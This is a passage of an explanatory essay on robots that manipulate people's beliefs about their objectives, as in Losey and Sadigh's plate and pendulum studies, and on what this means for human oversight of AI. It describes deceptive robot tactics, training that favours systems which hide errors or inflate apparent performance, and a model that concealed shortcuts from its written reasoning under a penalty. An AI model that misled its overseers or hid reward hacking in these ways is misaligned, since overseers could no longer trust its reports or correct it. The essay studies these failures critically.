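The tests themselves are flawed. Ten people should give 9 degrees of freedom, as in the tests of time upright and effort, but the figure of 19 implies that two pairs of answers from each person were treated as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates this error with researchers who test ten rats on three days and then analyse the data as if they had tested thirty rats. Repeated measurements give more information about each rat but don't increase the number of rats, and treating them as independent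 usually makes results look more certain than they are.

In the worst case, each person's two answers differ between the robots by the same amount, so the second answer adds no information. Averaging the two answers would then reduce each t value by about 31%. The result for the robot's objective would fall from 4.5 to 3.1, which is still significant with 9 degrees of freedom (p is about .013). The result for adaptation would fall from 3.0 to about 2.1, below the 2.26 needed at the usual 5% level. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people judged the two robots' objectives differently, but uncertain whether they adapted more to the Trust robot.

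Such problems are common in this kind of research. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recommend using at least four statements to measure a complex attitude. Losey and Sadigh used two per topic. Schrum and colleagues examined 110 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction and found only three that both designed and tested such scales properly.

### The case for a robot that helps less

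Losey and Sadigh want this behaviour because of rehabilitation, where a robot that guides a patient's arm can easily help too much. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls the result slacking, an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. He considers preventing it essential, because patients must make an effort for practice to change the nervous system. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, an early version of a robot called the Lokomat did not actively address slacking, and in the other, the robot moved the wrists of passive patients.

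There is some direct evidence that slacking harms recovery. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more had smaller reductions in impairment. The Nash robot in the pendulum study would encourage this kind of passivity because it balances the pendulum whether or not the person does anything.

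These findings support getting patients to work, but they do not show that a robot should mislead them. Robotic assistance also helps patients. In a meta-analysis reported in the same paper, it reduced motor impairment by about 0.4 standard deviations, though the analysis covered only about 300 patients and the studies varied considerably. Reinkensmeyer says assistance also lets patients succeed at movements, which improves their motivation and confidence. Tipping the pendulum increased effort but reduced success, so a robot that did this might discourage a patient.

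Rehabilitation engineers already have a more direct way to reduce slacking, called assist-as-needed control. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* describes a robot that leaves patients in control while they can move on their own and helps only when their performance falls below an acceptable level. Losey had worked on such a controller himself, in *Minimal Assist-as-Needed Controller for Upper Limb Robotic Rehabilitation* (2016). This approach doesn't require patients to believe anything false, since they still have to make the effort even if they know exactly how the robot works. The obvious comparison for the pendulum study would have been a robot that stayed out of the way at the start and stepped in only when the pendulum was about to fall. If people had worked as hard with that robot, tipping the pendulum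 would have been unnecessary.

The model also leaves out recovery, the benefit that would justify misleading a patient. In the model, effort only lowers the person's reward. A rehabilitation robot that gets its patient to work harder therefore helps the patient only if its designers have correctly judged what the patient needs. The study could not measure recovery, because the volunteers were young, had no reported impairment and used the robot for ten short trials. Therapy takes many sessions, and *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) warns, based on simulations, that manipulation which helps at first may eventually lead people to stop using the robot.

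## Remedies, and what the result means for people who supervise AI

Losey and Sadigh advise that a robot start by assuming that a person learns fast. This protects the robot when its model of the person is wrong, but it doesn't protect people who fit the model, who are the ones the robot can mislead. Losey and Sadigh propose no safeguard for them. Other researchers, and later Losey himself, have designed robots that limit their influence or exert it more openly, but none of these designs fully protects the person.

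### A reward for gaining trust

Guo, Shi and Yang tried rewarding the robot for earning trust. In the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Trust is the probability that the person will follow the advice. It rises when the advice proves right and falls when the advice proves wrong, and a failure counts twice as much as a success.

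The robot manipulated people when it assumed that those who reject its advice do the opposite. Under that assumption, a distrusted robot can get a person to use a gear by advising against it. Bad advice lowers trust further, which makes this tactic more reliable next time, so the robot benefits from staying distrusted. When the robot instead assumed that distrustful people fall back on their own judgment, it did not manipulate them.

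The remedy is to give the robot a bonus whenever its advice turns out to be right. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site. With the bonus, the robot gave straightforward advice in most situations when several sites were left to search, but it could still manipulate at the last site. The effect on the mission score depended on how much people trusted the robot at the start. With accurate sensors and people who really did the opposite of the robot's advice when they distrusted it, the average score barely changed if trust started at 0.67 (−798 without the bonus, −801 with it), but fell from −768 to −833 if trust started at 0.33.

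This bonus would not help the person at the dinner table. Guo, Shi and Yang use trust to mean confidence in the robot's advice. In Losey and Sadigh's sense, the plate-carrying robot never loses trust, because the person does the work and still assumes that the robot is not trying to influence them. A bonus for trust in that sense would reward the robot for preserving the assumption it exploits. A bonus for leaving the person with an accurate estimate of θ_r would be more useful. The robot with θ_r = 0.2 gains 0.4 by holding back a plate, so a bonus of more than 0.4 for honesty would outweigh that gain, but its designers would have to know how much the robot stood to gain.

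### A public rule for sending signals

Another option is to let the robot influence people but publish its rule for doing so in advance. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, applied this idea to self-driving cars at intersections. They used Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which a sender commits to a rule for sending signals before learning the facts, and the receiver knows both the rule and what the sender wants.

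They illustrate the model with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can design the investigation but must report its result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict in 30% of cases.

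The prosecutor does better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Guilty and innocent defendants with that result then each make up 30% of all cases. On seeing "guilty", the judge therefore considers guilt 50% likely, and she convicts because ties in this example go to the prosecutor. The conviction rate rises from 30% to 60%, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works and why he designed it that way.

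The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She is right 70% of the time, just as she would have been by always acquitting. Because she knows the rule, the signal cannot leave her worse off on average than no signal, but the prosecutor still gets the verdicts he wants.

Peng and colleagues add a trust level, here written τ, for how far the receiver lets a signal change their mind:

belief after the signal = (1 − τ) × belief before it + τ × belief given by Bayes' rule

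At τ = 1 the receiver takes full account of the signal, and at τ = 0 they ignore it. Peng and colleagues apply this formula to drivers, but applying it to the judge shows what some distrust would do for her:

| Judge's trust (τ) | Highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 47% | 83% |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | 30% | 100% |
| below 2/7 | 0% | 70% |

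A judge who partly discounts the signal forces the prosecutor to make it more accurate. If she discounts it too much, no investigation can change her verdict, and she loses the benefit of the evidence. The calculation assumes that the prosecutor knows how sceptical she is.

In the driving version, a self-driving car is programmed to make human drivers careful, and signals by nudging forward. The simulated drivers initially think there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and their trust level is 0.6. The car always nudges before going, and under the published rule it also nudges about 22% of the time before stopping. Drivers behaved cautiously in 38% of encounters, compared with the 20% expected if the car nudged only before going, and there were no collisions. A car programmed on the false assumption that drivers trusted it fully nudged too little to persuade them, went ahead anyway and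 collided in about 20% of encounters.

Peng and colleagues present this as influence without deception. The car is honest about how often it bluffs, but a driver facing a particular nudge cannot tell whether it is a bluff. The rational person in the plate game is in a similar position under the uniform prior. Peng and colleagues did not test human drivers, who would first have to learn the rule.

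### Influence that lasts

People can also protect themselves by learning from experience. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet a self-driving car 36 times each. The car was rewarded for slowing them down. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car more often than at the start, and those in the simulator made more progress along the road. The exception was the roundabout in the online study, where people had rarely yielded even at the start.

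Losey's group treated this fading influence as a problem to solve. In one study, 11 people each crossed paths with a drone 25 times under each of two controllers. One controller added a reward for keeping people uncertain about the drone's objective, so the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. It had to back away less than a drone that always yielded at the same distance. In another study, 20 people drove alongside a self-driving car that modelled how they would adapt. The car kept slowing them down or crossing ahead of them through 30 encounters in each of two settings. Participants found this car harder to predict than the alternatives and said they had to change their driving more.

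These robots keep their influence by removing the protection that experience gave people. The drone does this by preventing people from reaching a firm conclusion about its objective, whereas the Trust robot leads a person to a particular one. Someone who remains uncertain is less likely to be confidently wrong, but still cannot plan around the robot.

Mun and colleagues, including Losey, tried to recover some of the trust that people lose in an unpredictable robot. Their controller for a merging car can favour influence, by keeping the other driver unsure whether the car will yield, or trust, by making the car's behaviour easy to predict. An adaptive version switches between the two, favouring influence when fewer than 60% of the car's last five merges have succeeded or when the other driver seems to expect the car to yield.

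Thirty people drove against each version 20 times and rated it on seven-point scales. The median ratings were:

| Controller | Trusted the car to behave safely | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence-only car (p = 0.0128). Mun and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two cars made people yield (p = 0.811), although a study of this size could miss a modest one. The compromise still favours the car. People rated their trust in the adaptive car below the midpoint of the scale, and felt as uneasy as they did with the influence-only version. The design weighs drivers' trust against getting them to yield, and drivers have no say in that weighting.

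### When withholding information helps

Requiring robots to reveal everything about themselves would have drawbacks too. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied teams in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but the person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused". When they build a tower together, for example, a capable robot can pick up any block, while a confused one can handle only the small ones.

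A transparent robot chooses actions that reveal its type, but this takes time, and the person then needs time to understand and adjust. In a short task, the team can do better when both types of robot build with small blocks. The researchers call such robots opaque. In their simulations, opacity was more often the best choice when interactions were short or people learned slowly.

They then tested 43 people, 30 in online driving tasks and 13 building towers with a robot arm. Both groups earned higher rewards with opaque robots and liked them about as much as transparent ones. The tower builders correctly identified the transparent robot's type 75% of the time and the opaque robot's type 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They may have earned more with the opaque robot because it chose the same blocks whatever its type, which made it easier to match.

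A capable robot that stacks only small blocks resembles a robot that could carry two plates but brings one. Both do less than they can, so the person can't tell what either robot can do. But the block-stacking robot gains only when the person does. To judge whether withheld information is harmful, the person needs to know what the robot is trying to achieve, and in Losey and Sadigh's model the person doesn't know this.

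### From co-workers to overseers

The person in the 2019 paper is the robot's co-worker. They can carry plates or push a table, but cannot correct the robot, retrain it or switch it off, so the result applies to people who supervise AI systems only by analogy. An overseer could make the same mistake of assuming that a system's behaviour was not shaped to influence their judgment. The consequences could be larger, since that judgment may determine what the system learns or is allowed to do next. Unlike the co-worker, an overseer can also run further tests or change what the system is rewarded for.

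Much of the theory about supervising AI starts from a different division of knowledge than Losey and Sadigh's paper. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to learn it, so it benefits from asking questions and watching what the person does. It has no separate objective that could conflict with the person's. The robot in Losey and Sadigh's paper has its own objective and knows the person's from the start.

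Problems can still arise when people see only part of what a system does. Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. They proved that training can then favour a system that makes its performance look better than it is, or one that performs worse in order to make a good impression. In one of their examples, the system gets better feedback by hiding error messages.

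*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide information from them. The paper defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person more information.

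In Emmons and colleagues' simplest example, the assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person is better off skipping it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

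The answer changes when the assistant knows something it cannot tell the person. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the machine. The assistant leads the person to a good choice by removing the incompatible versions. The person can take the shortened list at face value and still do as well as possible.

Emmons and colleagues say that such a person "observes naively". If a thermometer reads 37 degrees, they act as though it is 37 degrees, without considering that the assistant may have changed the reading. Formally, their behaviour is the best response to some assistant that does not interfere. The trusting person in Losey and Sadigh's model similarly gives the best response to an imagined Nash robot. Both may be assuming a more straightforward partner than they have, though the first may be wrong about the state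 of the world and the second about the robot's objective. Naivety does no harm with the software list, because the assistant and the person have the same objective.

Even a well-meaning assistant may show the person something false. In another example, the assistant is trying to learn whether the person prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones. Only ordinary machines are available, so it makes one look like a graphics machine and watches which the person chooses. It doesn't need to do this if the person can say which they prefer.

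Emmons and colleagues also show that a person who knows how the game works and the assistant's policy (its full rule for choosing actions) can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes. Calibrated beliefs match actual frequencies, so things the person considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference then makes the person less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why the researchers avoid calling it deception. If the policy changes between rounds, the person also needs to know the starting policy and the rule for changing it.

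Calibration does not prevent steering. The judge's beliefs are calibrated, yet half the people she convicts are innocent. Calibration is also hard to achieve, because nobody can write out the full policy of a large AI model in a form that an overseer could reason with. Emmons and colleagues show that calibrated probabilities over possible policies would be enough. The trusting person does not meet even this weaker requirement, because they give zero probability to policies that try to influence them. Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability, however many plates they watch the robot carry.

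An overseer can face a similar problem even when no robot is planning around a person's beliefs. In October 2026, for example, Google reported in "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" that it had accidentally applied a training penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Google found that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

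Google's result came from training, unlike the plate-carrying robot's bluff, and the model need not have predicted what a reader would conclude. The overseer's mistake is still like the trusting person's, since both treat the evidence as if nothing had changed what it shows. Someone who knew about the penalty could have given less weight to the fact that the model's reasoning didn't discuss shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
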